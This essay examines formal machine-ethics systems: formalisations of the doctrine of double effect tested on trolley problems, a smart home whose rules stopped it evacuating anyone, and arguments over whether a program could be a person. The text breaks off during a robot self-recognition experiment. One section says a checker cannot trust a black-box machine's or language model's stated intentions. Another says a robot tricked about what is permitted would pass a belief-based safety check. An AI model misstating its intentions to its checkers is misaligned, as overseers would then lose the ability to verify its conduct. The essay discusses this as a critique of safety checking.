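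Bringsjord's argument is a reason not to choose act utilitarianism as the car's ethical code, but it doesn't strictly show that the car would be unethical. A convinced utilitarian could say that the car is right to abandon you and that you are being selfish. To reach Bringsjord's conclusion, we have to add that people may pursue their own harmless plans, and anyone who accepts that has already rejected act utilitarianism.

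The obvious reply is to let the car compare only different ways of getting you to work. Bringsjord calls such a limit "strangely ad hoc" for designers who accept utilitarianism, but they could have a good utilitarian reason for it. If cars regularly abandoned their passengers, people would stop using them, and the cars would do very little good. A designer can therefore aim at the best results overall and still give the car fixed rules.

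The requirement of proof is a stronger reason to avoid act utilitarianism. Under O\*, Robot 2 can prove in a few lines that it may give the drug on time, because it ought not to delay the drug. To prove that it may turn left, a utilitarian car has to prove that no other action open to it would have better overall consequences, counting everyone affected and all later times. It won't have the facts or the time for such a proof, and under the 2006 method a car without a proof has to stop and ask a human.

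## Formalising the doctrine of double effect

Many people think that a doctor may give a dying patient morphine for pain even if it hastens death, but may not kill the patient to end the pain. Philosophers often explain the difference with the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of achieving something good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good.

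A robot that followed the doctrine would weigh consequences, as a utilitarian robot does, but it would refuse to bring about good consequences in certain ways. In 2017 Govindarajulu and Bringsjord turned the doctrine into conditions that a program can check. An action is permissible if:

1. it is not forbidden;
2. its net benefit is greater than some positive threshold γ;
3. the agent intends the good effects;
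4. the agent intends none of the bad effects;
5. the bad effects are not a means to the good ones;
6. if there are bad effects, the agent would rather not be in a situation that calls for the action.

They left the last condition for later work. In DCEC, their logic of belief, intention and duty, the other five look roughly like this:

```
not forbidden        Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t))
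net benefit          Γ ⊢ benefit(α, t, H) > γ
good intended        Γ ⊢ I(a, t, g)     for at least one good effect g
harm not intended    Γ ⊬ I(a, t, b)     for every bad effect b
harm not the means   Γ ⊢ ¬(b ▷ g)       for every bad effect b and good effect g
```

Γ is the agent's background knowledge, σ is the situation, and H is the latest time at which effects count. The sign ⊬ means "does not prove", and b ▷ g means that b is a means to g.

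The published version of the first line above has an extra negation sign in front of O. With that sign, an action passes if there is no proof that it *isn't* forbidden. A forbidden action would therefore pass, provided Γ is consistent, and an action would fail as soon as the robot proved that it was allowed. Deleting the sign, as above, makes the line match the paper's verbal description. Keeping the sign and changing ⊬ to ⊢ would also match the description, but it would be stricter, because the robot would need a proof that the action is allowed, as in the 2006 method.

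### What counts as a means

The event calculus says what events cause, but not whether one effect is a means to another. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test for this is to imagine the world without the things involved in the harm:

1. List the names and compound terms in the description of the harm. For "P3 is dead", the list includes P3.
2. Delete every formula in Γ that mentions anything on the list.
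3. If the remaining formulas prove that the good effect doesn't happen, the harm is a means to it.

The published formula gets step 2 backwards and keeps only the formulas that should go. The explanation around it makes the intention clear.

In their example, someone throws a stone at a window and the window breaks. It wouldn't have broken without the stone, so the throw is a means to the breakage. They concede that the definition is less intuitive when someone hits the window with a bat, because the window is involved in both the blow and the breakage. Step 2 deletes the window along with the bat, so the window can't break. The same is true of the stone, since the throw also involves the window. The program correctly counts the blow as a means to the breakage, but it would do the same if the bat had only tapped the glass and a bird had broken it a moment later.

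This matters in a hospital, where the same patient often receives both the harm and the benefit. Suppose a vaccine gives a patient a sore arm and, two weeks later, immunity. If we delete every formula that mentions the patient, nothing makes the patient immune. In the event calculus, a condition that nothing starts doesn't hold, so the remaining formulas prove that the patient isn't immune. The sore arm therefore counts as a means to immunity, and the robot may not vaccinate anyone. If a designer instead describes the benefit as the end of the patient's susceptibility, the vaccine passes because deleting those formulas leaves nobody susceptible, but a moral verdict shouldn't depend on that choice of words.

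### The switch and the push

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord test their conditions on two trolley problems, a type of case Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley on track 1 moves forward one position at each moment. P1 is at position 4 and P2 at position 5, and neither can get away in time. In one scenario the agent can switch the trolley from position 3 to track 2, where it will kill P3. In the other there is no switch, but the agent can push P3 onto track 1 at position 3, which will stop the trolley and kill P3. A death has a value of −1, everything else has a value of 0, and the threshold is 0.5.

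For the switch, the test for means goes like this:

1. The trolley turns onto track 2. P3 dies, and P1 and P2 live.
2. Delete every formula that mentions P3.
3. The agent still operates the switch and the trolley still turns, so P1 and P2 still live.
4. P3's death is therefore not a means to saving them.

For the push:

1. The trolley hits P3 and stops. P3 dies, and P1 and P2 live.
2. Delete every formula that mentions P3, including the one in which the agent pushes P3.
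3. Nothing is in the trolley's way, so it kills P1 and P2.
4. P3's death is therefore a means to saving them.

| Condition | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Not forbidden | met | met |
| Net benefit above 0.5 (two saved, one killed) | met | met |
| Agent intends to save P1 and P2 | met | met |
| Agent doesn't intend P3's death | met | met |
| P3's death is not the means | met | not met |

The program allows the switch and forbids the push, and the two cases differ only on the condition about means. This matches how people tend to judge them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord took their scenarios from an experiment by Marc Hauser and colleagues, in which participants' choices followed the doctrine whatever their background. They also cite a study by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which people judged a robot in such a dilemma differently from a human. A robot that copies the standards people apply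 to each other may therefore not do what people expect of a robot.

| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 39 | 38 |
| Simulating the scenario without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulating it with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking the condition about means | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |

Together with the 0.57 seconds for the conditions about prohibition and intention, the two cases took about 4.2 seconds.

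The published formula for net benefit permits throwing the switch only on a generous reading. It adds up the values of the conditions that an action starts and subtracts the values of those it ends. Throwing the switch starts P3's death but doesn't end the deaths of P1 and P2, which haven't happened, so on a literal reading it does only harm and fails the test. It passes if preventing a death counts as ending one, or if the program compares acting with doing nothing. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord probably made that comparison, since they simulated both options.

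The formula also counts each death once for every moment up to the horizon, so an earlier death counts as worse than a later one. Suppose only P1 is on track 1. Without the switch, P1 dies at moment 4, and with it, P3 dies at about moment 6. Killing P3 to save P1 then has a net benefit of 2, well above the threshold, although it only exchanges one life for another.

### What the designers put in and left out

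The designers wrote the duty to save P1 and P2 into Γ, and DCEC's rule for turning duties into intentions produced the intention to save them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would prefer the agent to derive the duty from more basic premises, but they point out that experimenters also tell their human subjects to save the people on the track. The duty is that two people not die, which isn't an action and so doesn't fit DCEC's published grammar.

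The duty also conflicts with the doctrine in the push case. The robot ought to save P1 and P2, but it can do so only by pushing P3, which the doctrine forbids. A designer could limit the duty to saving people by permissible means, but the robot would then have to apply the doctrine to determine its duty, and the doctrine's conditions refer to intentions that come from that duty.

Everything in the simulations is certain, so the switch always works and P3 never jumps clear. The group's *Strength Factors* (2017) proposes an uncertainty system for the same family of logics, and Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Modeling morality using logic programming* (2016) deals with uncertain actions in a different framework. The overall test also lies outside DCEC, so a program can find that an action passes, but a robot can't yet reason that the nurse knows that the robot's action passes.

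Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) returned to the condition the group had left out later that year, in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, and split it in two. The agent must want to be in a different situation where it could do something harmless, and must believe that it wouldn't perform the action there. The second part is a counterfactual, a claim about what would be true if something false were true. They count "if φ were true, ψ would be" as provable if some part of Γ is consistent with φ and, together with φ, proves ψ.

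This condition is too easy to satisfy. In one of their examples, Γ contains "All humans are mortal" and "Socrates is human". If we keep only the statement about all humans, we can prove that if Socrates were not mortal, he would not be human. But if we keep only the statement about Socrates, we can prove that if he were not mortal, he would still be human. So a proof that a robot would behave differently in another situation doesn't rule out a proof that it would behave the same way there.

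The search can also be slow, since in the worst case the program has to try every subset of Γ, and 39 formulas have about 550 billion subsets. For the trolley cases, the two parts took 0.78 and 8.4 seconds. The proofs rely on a premise that every agent outside a dilemma chooses actions with only good effects, so a robot eager to kill P3 would seem to pass as easily as a reluctant one.

### Looking for means in chains of causes

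Other researchers have formalised the doctrine in logic programming, which has no operators for belief or intention. *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) describes the trolley's movements in a version of the event calculus that contains no ethics, and adds the doctrine as a separate layer of rules. An event is undesirable if it ends a right, such as the right to life. One rule forbids an action if it causes an undesirable event that prevents another undesirable event. Pushing the onlooker causes a crash that kills him and prevents the crash that would have killed five workmen, so the program forbids it. Switching the trolley to the side track prevents the crash with the workmen directly, and the death on the side track doesn't prevent anything, so the program permits it.

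Unlike Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's formula, these rules distinguish preventing a harm from ending one. But they compare harms and benefits only one pair of events at a time. An action that caused ten accidents, each killing one person, to prevent a single accident with five victims would pass, because none of the ten would be worse than the one it prevented.

Berreby and colleagues also equate intending an event with using it as a means. They therefore do not have to find out what the agent intends, but their test misses some bad intentions. Someone who diverts the trolley because he hates the person on the side track would pass it, though he would fail Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test if the program knew of his intention.

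Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, ask whether the good effect would still have happened without the harm. In one of their examples, a terror bomber kills civilians to frighten the enemy into ending the war, while a tactical bomber destroys a military target and kills the same number of civilians nearby. The program supposes that the bombing went ahead but no civilians died:

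1. In the terror bombing, the civilians' deaths cause the terror and the terror ends the war. Without the deaths the war goes on. The deaths are a means, and the bombing is impermissible.
2. In the tactical bombing, the loss of the target ends the war. Without the deaths it still ends. The deaths are a side effect, and the bombing is permissible.

This test removes the harm and leaves the people in place, so it handles the vaccine correctly. A patient whose arm didn't get sore would still become immune. With the push, however, the result depends on which harm the designer lists. P3's body stops the trolley, and would do so even if P3 survived. If the designer lists P3's death as the harm, the program therefore classifies the death as a side effect and allows the push. The program forbids the push if the designer lists the collision instead, as Pereira and Saptawijaya do in their own trolley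 examples.

Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes it among the criticisms of the doctrine. A harm can be so close to the means that it seems dishonest to separate them, but there is no agreed rule for how close is too close. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's cruder test avoids the problem in the push case because it deletes P3, but that deletion also means it gives the wrong answer in the vaccine case.

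Both tests also fail when the agent does more harm than necessary. Suppose five people are in danger and the agent pushes two onlookers onto the track, either of whom would have stopped the trolley. If we delete one onlooker, the other still saves the five, so neither death counts as a means. The tests therefore permit pushing two people but not one. In an example with two allied countries, Pereira and Saptawijaya avoid this problem by asking what would have happened if neither country had killed any civilians, but someone has to know that this is the right question for the case.

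*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) continues Berreby and colleagues' work and offers a more general solution. In its example, two factories discharge waste into a lake at the same time, and either discharge alone would leave a village without drinking water. Both discharges are causes, even though preventing only one of them would not have saved the water. Sarmiento and colleagues use a test from the legal scholar Richard Wright, by which something is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough for the result. By this test, each onlooker's body would count as a cause of the trolley's stopping. They also proved that their logic program finds exactly the causes that meet their definition.

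### Diverting the trolley onto a loop

In another trolley problem, the side track loops back towards the five people, and a man on the loop will stop the trolley with his body. Without him, diverting the trolley would not save the five, so hitting him is a means and the doctrine forbids the diversion. Yet 56% of the people in one study thought the diversion permissible, as do most moral philosophers. Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to allow it, distinguishing acting *in order to* hit the man from acting *because* the trolley will hit him.

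Pereira and Saptawijaya approximate this distinction by checking whether anyone had to put the man on the loop. If he was already there, their program allows the diversion under triple effect. If the agent also has to push him onto the loop, the program forbids it under both doctrines.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that their formalisation covers triple effect too, since it allows harm as a means if the agent doesn't intend it. This amounts to dropping the condition about means, which was the only one the push failed, so the program would also allow the agent to push P3 in front of the trolley. To distinguish the two cases, the program would need to infer that a person who pushes someone in front of a trolley intends the collision, but the published rules derive intentions only from duties.

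### The house that would not evacuate

Trolley problems are a limited test, because their designers know in advance which answer they want. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that followed the doctrine and failed in a way its designers hadn't foreseen. During a fire at night, the home can turn on the lights, tell people to evacuate, do both or do neither. People can leave only if they can see. Getting everyone out is worth 10, and having the lights on is worth −1 because it uses electricity.

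1. If the home does both, the total is 9, which is clearly positive.
2. But the lights let people see, seeing lets them leave, and leaving makes them safe.
3. So a bad effect, having the lights on, is a means to a good one.
4. The doctrine forbids this, and the home doesn't evacuate anyone.

The other options also fail, so the home had no permissible choice. Evacuating in the dark achieves nothing, and neither using the lights alone nor doing nothing produces the positive total that the rules also require.

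Dennis and Fisher say the system's builders couldn't agree on how to fix it. They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on, so that the bad effect is no longer part of the chain that leads to safety. That works here but depends on describing the case in the right way. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's conditions would have given the same result, because they set a minimum size for the net benefit but not for a harm that serves as a means. A designer could allow trivial harms as means, but would then have to say how much harm is trivial.

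These rules looked reasonable, and even their designers missed the problem. Dennis and Fisher conclude that it isn't enough for the people affected by a system to read and approve its rules. They recommend also proving how the system behaves in particular scenarios, for example that the home is evacuated whenever there is a fire, by day or by night.

### Checking machines that don't use logic

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also want to apply their conditions to machines of other designs, including neural networks. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a machine satisfies the doctrine. In their example, two self-driving cars each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. The first does so only to spare the person. The second has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do it whenever it can. They behave the same way, but only the first satisfies the doctrine.

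A checker therefore needs to know what the machine intends and what it treats as forbidden. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call this the gray-box requirement. A black box, which reveals only its inputs and outputs, does not meet this requirement. Such a machine could state its intentions, but the checker would have to trust the statement. The same caution applies to today's language models, even though they can explain their intentions fluently.

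Knowing what a machine values isn't enough either, because agents don't intend everything they value. Most people would highly value winning a million dollars, but few intend to win it, because they know they probably can't.

Some designs come close to meeting the requirement. A classical planning program has an explicit goal, which can serve as its intention. For such programs, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest that one effect is a means to another if a step of the plan requires the first and a later step produces the second. This definition is too broad. Suppose a robot spills some water, mops it up and then delivers a patient's medicine. Mopping requires a wet floor, and the delivery comes later, so the wet floor counts as a means to delivering the medicine.

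They suggest adding explicit goals to machines that maximise a reward under uncertainty, and dividing each state into separate features so that a checker can tell good effects from bad. These proposals are only sketches, and they require designers to build the machine with the checker in mind.

It is also unclear what the car that likes killing dogs should do if it fails the check. Hitting the person would be worse, so it should still hit the dog. The check is therefore more useful before the car goes on sale, when engineers can still remove that preference, than for filtering its actions in an emergency.

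### Self-sacrifice and admiration

The original conditions forbid some heroic acts. If a bystander jumps in front of the trolley to stop it, the harm to the bystander is a means to saving the others. Govindarajulu and colleagues' revised version, restated in 2019, allows harm as a means when the agent knows that only it will be harmed. This could be useful for robots, which most people would gladly see destroyed to save a human life. But the exception would rarely apply if destroying a robot also harmed its owner or the patients who relied on it.

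The revised version also requires only that the agent *believes* the action is allowed and does enough good, whereas the earlier version required this to be true. This is a fair way to decide whether to blame someone but less suitable as a safety check, because a robot tricked into thinking a harmful action is allowed and beneficial would meet both conditions.

In 2018 Govindarajulu and colleagues tried something quite different, a formalisation of virtue ethics, in which the right action is roughly what a virtuous person would do. They follow the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who thinks that we identify virtuous people by admiring them and then learn by studying them. In their version:

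1. A robot admires someone's action if it believes that the action's total value is positive and that the action has no bad effects. A further condition allows some robots to be more easily impressed than others.
2. Someone whose actions the robot has admired at least n times becomes an exemplar.
3. The robot looks for types of action that the exemplar performs in many situations.
4. It generalises from those situations by replacing the parts that differ with a variable. From "Jack is hungry" and "Jill is hungry", for example, it gets "x is hungry".

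Govindarajulu and colleagues give the example of an honest market seller, who says "broken" when an item is broken and "unbroken" when it isn't. The robot learns that when x holds, it should say x. They read this as a rule about always reporting the condition of an item correctly. But the formula doesn't limit x to the condition of items, so x could be any condition. A hospital robot with this rule would announce every patient's diagnosis to anyone in the room. Two examples are too few to teach a robot when honesty requires it to speak.

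The definition of admiration is also too demanding, because it excludes any action with a bad effect. The robot couldn't admire a firefighter who burned her hands while rescuing a child, or someone who switched the trolley, saving two people but killing one. It would therefore have no exemplars for the dilemmas the doctrine of double effect addresses.

Govindarajulu and colleagues call their formalisation embryonic and say that it needs realistic examples and an account of where its values come from. The lack of an account of values is the more serious gap, because the robot admires people for producing good results, and whoever assigns values to those results has already decided whom it will admire. Govindarajulu and colleagues doubt whether an earlier formal theory of virtue, by the philosopher Thomas Hurka, differs from judging actions by their consequences, and the same doubt applies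 to their own theory.

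## Whether a logical specification could amount to a person

Some programs check a robot's actions against an ethical code or the doctrine of double effect. They reason about beliefs, intentions and duties, and their proofs are the same whether or not the robot has any experiences. John Pollock thought a program with the right structure would have experiences and be a person, but Selmer Bringsjord thinks no program could be a person, however well it imitated one.

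### Being a person and passing for one

Pollock and Bringsjord mean much the same thing by "person". *Pollock on How to Build a Person* (1993), a critical notice of Pollock's book, quotes his description of a person as "a thing that literally thinks, feels, and is conscious". Bringsjord's standard, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on AI, also includes phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with a toothache.

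The entry calls the attempt to build such machines "strong" AI. "Weak" AI aims only at machines that appear to have our mental powers. The hardest target for weak AI is the Total Turing Test, in which a machine must pass for human in everything it does, including throwing a baseball and teaching a class.

In *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, imagines a friendly computer with a pressure sensor. A user hits it, and its replies become curt. When the user logs in the next day, it prints, "You hit me yesterday. That hurt!" Engineers could build this with very simple technology. The computer stores a record of the blow and uses it to select what to print. The philosopher Ned Block calls this kind of availability for reasoning, speech and action "access consciousness". It doesn't follow that the blow hurt, and Rapaport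 leaves readers to decide whether the signal from the sensor could itself be the computer's pain.

"Person" can also mean a moral or legal status. Rapaport (1998), in *How minds can be computational systems*, predicts that people will treat machines that pass the Turing test as persons, morally and perhaps legally, as the law already treats corporations. This may well happen, but a corporation can own a building and be sued without feeling anything, so a court couldn't settle Pollock and Bringsjord's disagreement about what such a machine would be by giving it rights.

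### Pollock's argument

Pollock's case goes roughly like this:

1. Every mental event is a physical event. A particular pain, for example, is a particular event in someone's nervous system.
2. Persons are physical objects.
3. What makes an event a pain or a belief is its role in a system of states that cause one another and cause behaviour. Something is a person if we can match its states with ours in such a way that, given the match, it is mostly rational.
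4. A computer's states can cause one another in the same pattern.
5. So a computer that fully implements the right theory of rationality thinks, feels and is conscious. It is a person.

Banaji (1992), in *The physical and mental bases of thought*, explains Pollock's defence of the first premise by comparing it with holding a ball. Someone who looks at a ball while holding it has two very different experiences of its roundness, but isn't tempted to think there are two balls. Pollock thinks we could likewise sense one event in two ways, by feeling a pain and by observing the neurons involved. He thinks this idea seems strange only because our brains are hidden, and that we would find it commonplace if we had transparent heads and could watch the same neurons fire whenever we felt a certain pain.

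Watching the neurons would show that their activity and the pain always occur together, but we'd expect the same if the neurons caused the pain and the pain was something separate. Pollock's view has the advantage of being simpler. But someone who accepts it can still reject his conclusion. Digestion is a physical process that no program carries out, and pain could similarly be a physical process that happens in brains and not in computers. The argument depends mainly on the third premise, which is meant to rule this out.

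Pollock gives a good explanation of why a rational agent would need to observe its own mind. OSCAR has to keep track of how things look as well as how they are, so that it can stop trusting its colour vision under a red lamp. Pollock therefore gives the creatures in his fable, the Oscarites, three sets of sensors. The first detects the outside world, the second detects what the first is doing, and the third makes the Oscarites aware of these lower-level sensors. An Oscarite has two unrelated ways of finding out about the same event, so it might well wonder how its mind is related to its body.

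A car's diagnostic computer also monitors sensors, and hardly anyone thinks it is conscious. Pollock could reply that the car lacks the rest of the architecture, but he would still need to explain why adding the rest would turn monitoring into feeling.

The third premise has a worse problem. Suppose one robot goes into state X when it sees a tomato and state Y when it sees grass. Its rules take it from X to "That is red" and from Y to "That is green". A second robot has X and Y swapped, with its rules changed to match. The two robots reason in exactly the same way. If X is what red looks like to the first robot, tomatoes look to the second robot the way grass looks to the first. So an agent's rational architecture doesn't determine what colours look like to it. *Pollock on How to Build a Person* notes that Pollock used an objection like this in 1987 against defining experiences by their function,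 and later dropped it without saying why. If the architecture doesn't determine which experiences an agent has, it may not determine whether it has any.

Pollock (2007) later compared a person to a virtual machine, such as a word processor running on a computer. The word processor isn't identical to the computer, because two copies can run at once, and closing one leaves the computer intact. But it depends on the computer as a statue depends on its clay, and involves nothing supernatural. Pollock thinks a person depends on a body in a similar way. He also requires the physical states to cause one another in the pattern that defines the machine, so a film showing every state of OSCAR's memory in the right order would not be a person. This restriction is useful, but it describes only structure, so it doesn't answer the objection about colours.

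Pollock expected a fully functional OSCAR to settle the question. In a 1995 passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that we would then attribute thoughts and feelings to it "with precisely the same credentials" as we do to human beings. But the credentials would differ, because other people have brains like ours and nobody designed them to reason as we do. Engineers did design OSCAR to reason that way, so its resemblance to us would have an explanation that doesn't involve feelings.

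### From hyper-logicism to a project that must fail

Bringsjord once defended a more extreme position than Pollock's. Bringsjord and Zenzen (1991), in *In Defense of Hyper-Logicist AI*, set out three theses:

- Persons are Turing machines, the idealised computers that Alan Turing described in 1936.
- AI can build a person whose beliefs, hopes and fears all have formulas as their objects.
- AI can build a person with no mental processing that those formulas can't represent.

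They openly assumed the first thesis. Their opponents, researchers who preferred neural networks, also took it for granted that minds compute. The logicists added that for every neural network there is a Turing machine that computes the same functions, so choosing logic doesn't limit what a machine can do in principle.

The obvious objection to the second thesis is that people rarely reason by logic and do it badly when they try. Bringsjord and Zenzen replied with an analogy from the history of geometry. For two thousand years, nearly everyone thought Euclid's geometry was the only possible one. Mathematicians then found alternatives, and Einstein used one to describe the universe. Human minds may similarly be only one kind, and others might easily follow a sentence with 17 nested quantifiers. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that we can't rule out such minds, not that anyone can build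 one.

They supported the third thesis with a thought experiment set in 2047. A scientist removes a newborn girl's brain and keeps it alive in a vat, where electrodes supply all the signals her senses would have provided. The girl, whom they called Sue, grows up with experiences as vivid as ours but no contact with the world. They argued that AI could therefore build a similar agent that thought entirely in symbols. But Sue still has a brain full of neurons, and the electrodes feed it the same kind of signals that eyes and ears would. At most, her case shows that a mind can do without a body. They also conceded that there may be a sound argument that Sue is not a person in the full sense, which makes her an odd example to rely on.

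A year later Bringsjord rejected the first thesis. In his 1992 book, *What Robots Can and Can't Be*, he argues that the Person Building Project will fail even as machines pass ever harder Turing tests. He relies largely on an argument that persons are not automata, which draws on free will, introspection, Gödel's theorem and the work of the philosopher John Searle. If that argument works, hyper-logicism's other two theses also fail, because a robot that consists of formulas and rules for processing them is an automaton.

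Language models have since confirmed his prediction about conversation. This doesn't favour him over Pollock, who also expected machines to behave like us.

### Whether a robot can be wrong about its own pain

Bringsjord's argument from introspection applies specifically to logicist robots, because it depends on their beliefs being formulas in a memory. Rapaport sets it out in detail. In outline:

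1. Necessarily, if a person believes that they seem to be in pain, then they do seem to be in pain. People can be wrong about whether a tooth is damaged, but not about whether it seems to hurt.
2. A logicist robot believes something if the formula for it is in its knowledge base.
3. A hardware fault could put the formula for "I seem to be in pain" into the knowledge base of a robot that doesn't seem to be in pain.
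4. That robot would be wrong about how things seem to it. So it lacks a property that every person has.

Rapaport replies that seeming to be in pain is the same as believing that one is in pain. The principle in step 1 then means that anyone who believes that they believe they are in pain does believe they are in pain. His group's program, Cassie, could satisfy this principle with a built-in rule that made it accept "I am in pain" whenever it accepted "I believe that I am in pain". If the new belief contradicted another, a separate part of the program would make Cassie give up one of the two.

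Such a rule would make mistakes rare, but the same fault could also disable the rule, and Bringsjord needs the principle to hold necessarily. Rapaport's other reply is stronger. A fault in someone's brain might give them a false belief about how things seem to them, in which case people don't satisfy the principle either. Someone who expects a burn may cry out when touched with an ice cube, and it isn't obvious that they were right, even for a moment, about what they felt. Bringsjord would have to show that people can't be mistaken about their own experience, and it's hard to see how he could do so without already assuming that minds differ from machines.

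### The Chinese Room

In Searle's thought experiment of 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes back other characters. His answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle's argument is:

1. The man does everything that a computer does when it runs a program for answering questions in Chinese.
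2. He doesn't understand Chinese.
3. So running the program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

Since a person can understand a language, it would follow that running a program isn't enough to make a machine a person.

Logicist programs are a clear target for this argument because theorem provers work on the shapes of formulas. An engineer could replace "marble" with "q7" and "basket" with "q8" throughout a robot's memory, and every proof about Sally's marble would still be valid. The proofs don't require the robot to know what the symbols stand for, even though its designers do.

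The standard answer, the Systems Reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, and the whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. As Rapaport points out, a computer's processor likewise adds only when it runs a program for addition.

Searle responded by having the man memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The man is now the whole system, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Pollock's view of virtual machines suggests an answer. One computer can run two word processors, and text typed into one doesn't appear in the other. Similarly, the man's brain might support a second mind that understands Chinese, although the English-speaking mind can't access what it knows. This possibility sounds bizarre, but memorising a rule book for an entire language is also a bizarre idea.

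The Systems Reply shows that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow, because a whole can have abilities that its parts lack. But to show that the system understands anything, we also need an account of how symbols could mean something to a machine, and Rapaport offers one. Cassie stores its beliefs in a network of symbols, and a symbol's meaning for Cassie is its position in that network. Renaming the symbol "marble" to "q7" doesn't change its meaning, because it keeps the same connections. In Rapaport's example, a program that calculates greatest common divisors, and can also explain what they are and how it finds them, understands them as well as a student who has just learned the method.

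The example is persuasive for arithmetic, where understanding a concept may be little more than knowing how it relates to others, but less so for "marble", since the same pattern of connections might fit a different subject. Rapaport partly deals with this by letting perception produce some of the symbols, so that q7 appears when there is a marble in front of the camera. A hyper-logicist agent that only exchanged strings of symbols through a keyboard wouldn't have this link.

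### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved, provided that a program could list its axioms. For each such system F, he constructed a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". The philosopher J. R. Lucas used the theorem in 1961 to argue that minds are not machines:

1. Suppose that some program can prove exactly what a certain mathematician can prove. The program corresponds to a formal system F.
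2. If F is consistent, it doesn't prove G.
3. That is just what G states, so G is true.
4. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, but F can't prove it.
5. So the mathematician can do something that F can't. This holds for any F, so no program matches the mathematician.

The argument doesn't depend on how good machines are at mathematics, because even a program that outdid every human mathematician would have its own sentence G.

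The flaw is in step 4. Steps 2 and 3 establish only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Gödel also showed that F can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, and there's no reason to think the mathematician can do better. F would be a complete description of the mathematician's abilities, presumably an enormous one, and experts have been wrong about the consistency of much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege trusted the axioms from which he hoped to derive arithmetic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them.

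The physicist Roger Penrose tried to avoid this problem. In his version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the mathematician reasons about being F:

1. Suppose that F contains every method of proof that I can use and fully trust.
2. My methods never lead to falsehoods. So F doesn't either, and nor does F′, which is F with the added assumption "I am F".
3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ doesn't prove it.
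4. But I have just worked out that this sentence is true, using only my own methods and the assumption that I am F. F′ was supposed to include everything I could work out in that way.
5. That is a contradiction, so I am not F.

The entry doesn't say whether this succeeds. The best reply is from the philosopher David Chalmers, who found that the confidence in step 2 leads to a contradiction even if machines are never mentioned. Let H be the sentence "The mathematician never accepts H as proved", and suppose the mathematician is certain that their methods never lead to falsehoods.

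1. If the mathematician accepted H as proved, H would be true, and so they wouldn't accept it. Therefore they don't accept it.
2. That is what H states. So they have now proved H, and they accept it.

This resembles the paradox of the knower, which caused trouble for early logics of knowledge. Any reasoner that can follow the argument, computer or not, faces the same problem. The contradiction in Penrose's step 5 is therefore a reason to give up the certainty in step 2, and we can't infer from it whether the mathematician is F.

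Even a successful Gödelian argument would be a strange guide to personhood. It would show that some people have a mathematical ability that no program has, but small children can't follow Gödel's proof, and they are persons too.

### What a proof of impossibility would have to show

Rapaport wrote *Will AI Succeed?* as the "Yes" half of a proposed debate book, and Bringsjord was to write the "No" half. He takes AI to be the study of how much of cognition, including reasoning, perception and language, is computable. Computability is a mathematical notion, so he thinks only a mathematical or logical argument could show that something isn't computable.

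Turing's result about the halting problem is his model of such a proof. If a program H could always determine whether a given program would eventually stop on a given input, we could use H to write another program, D. D takes a program's code as input and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own code. If it would, D runs forever. Otherwise, D stops. When given its own code, D would therefore stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

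No comparable proof about cognition has won general acceptance. Rapaport concludes that there is no scientific reason to believe that cognition isn't computable, except possibly for phenomenal experience. He suspects that such a proof is impossible, because cognition is too vague a notion for a theorem.

Rapaport is right that the Gödelian arguments don't meet this standard. But the lack of a proof of impossibility leaves the question open, and his view is difficult to refute because, if some mental feature turned out not to be computable, he would be willing to consider whether it was essential to cognition or only a side effect of how brains are built. The growing list of mental tasks that programs can do is better evidence for his view.

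His conclusion is also compatible with much of what Bringsjord believes. In 1998 Rapaport distinguished what is computable from what something computes. We can compute the orbits of the planets, but the planets may not be computing anything. For cognition to be computable in this sense, a program only has to produce the right output for each input, and Bringsjord already expects machines to do that in ever stricter tests. Rapaport also makes the stronger claim that any device performing the right computations would think. That claim depends on his answer to the Chinese Room, and the halting problem doesn't help establish it.

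### Tests for parts of personhood

Some researchers have tried to test for particular abilities that persons have. In 2015 Bringsjord's group gave three small Nao robots a puzzle based on one that the philosopher Luciano Floridi had proposed for telling conscious people from robots.

1. The experimenter tells the robots that two of them have received a "dumbing pill", which prevents them from speaking, and that the third has received a placebo. (The "pill" is a tap on the head.)
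2. The experimenter asks which pill they received. None of them can work it out, so each tries to say "I don't know."
3. Two stay silent. The third hears the words and recognises the voice as its own.
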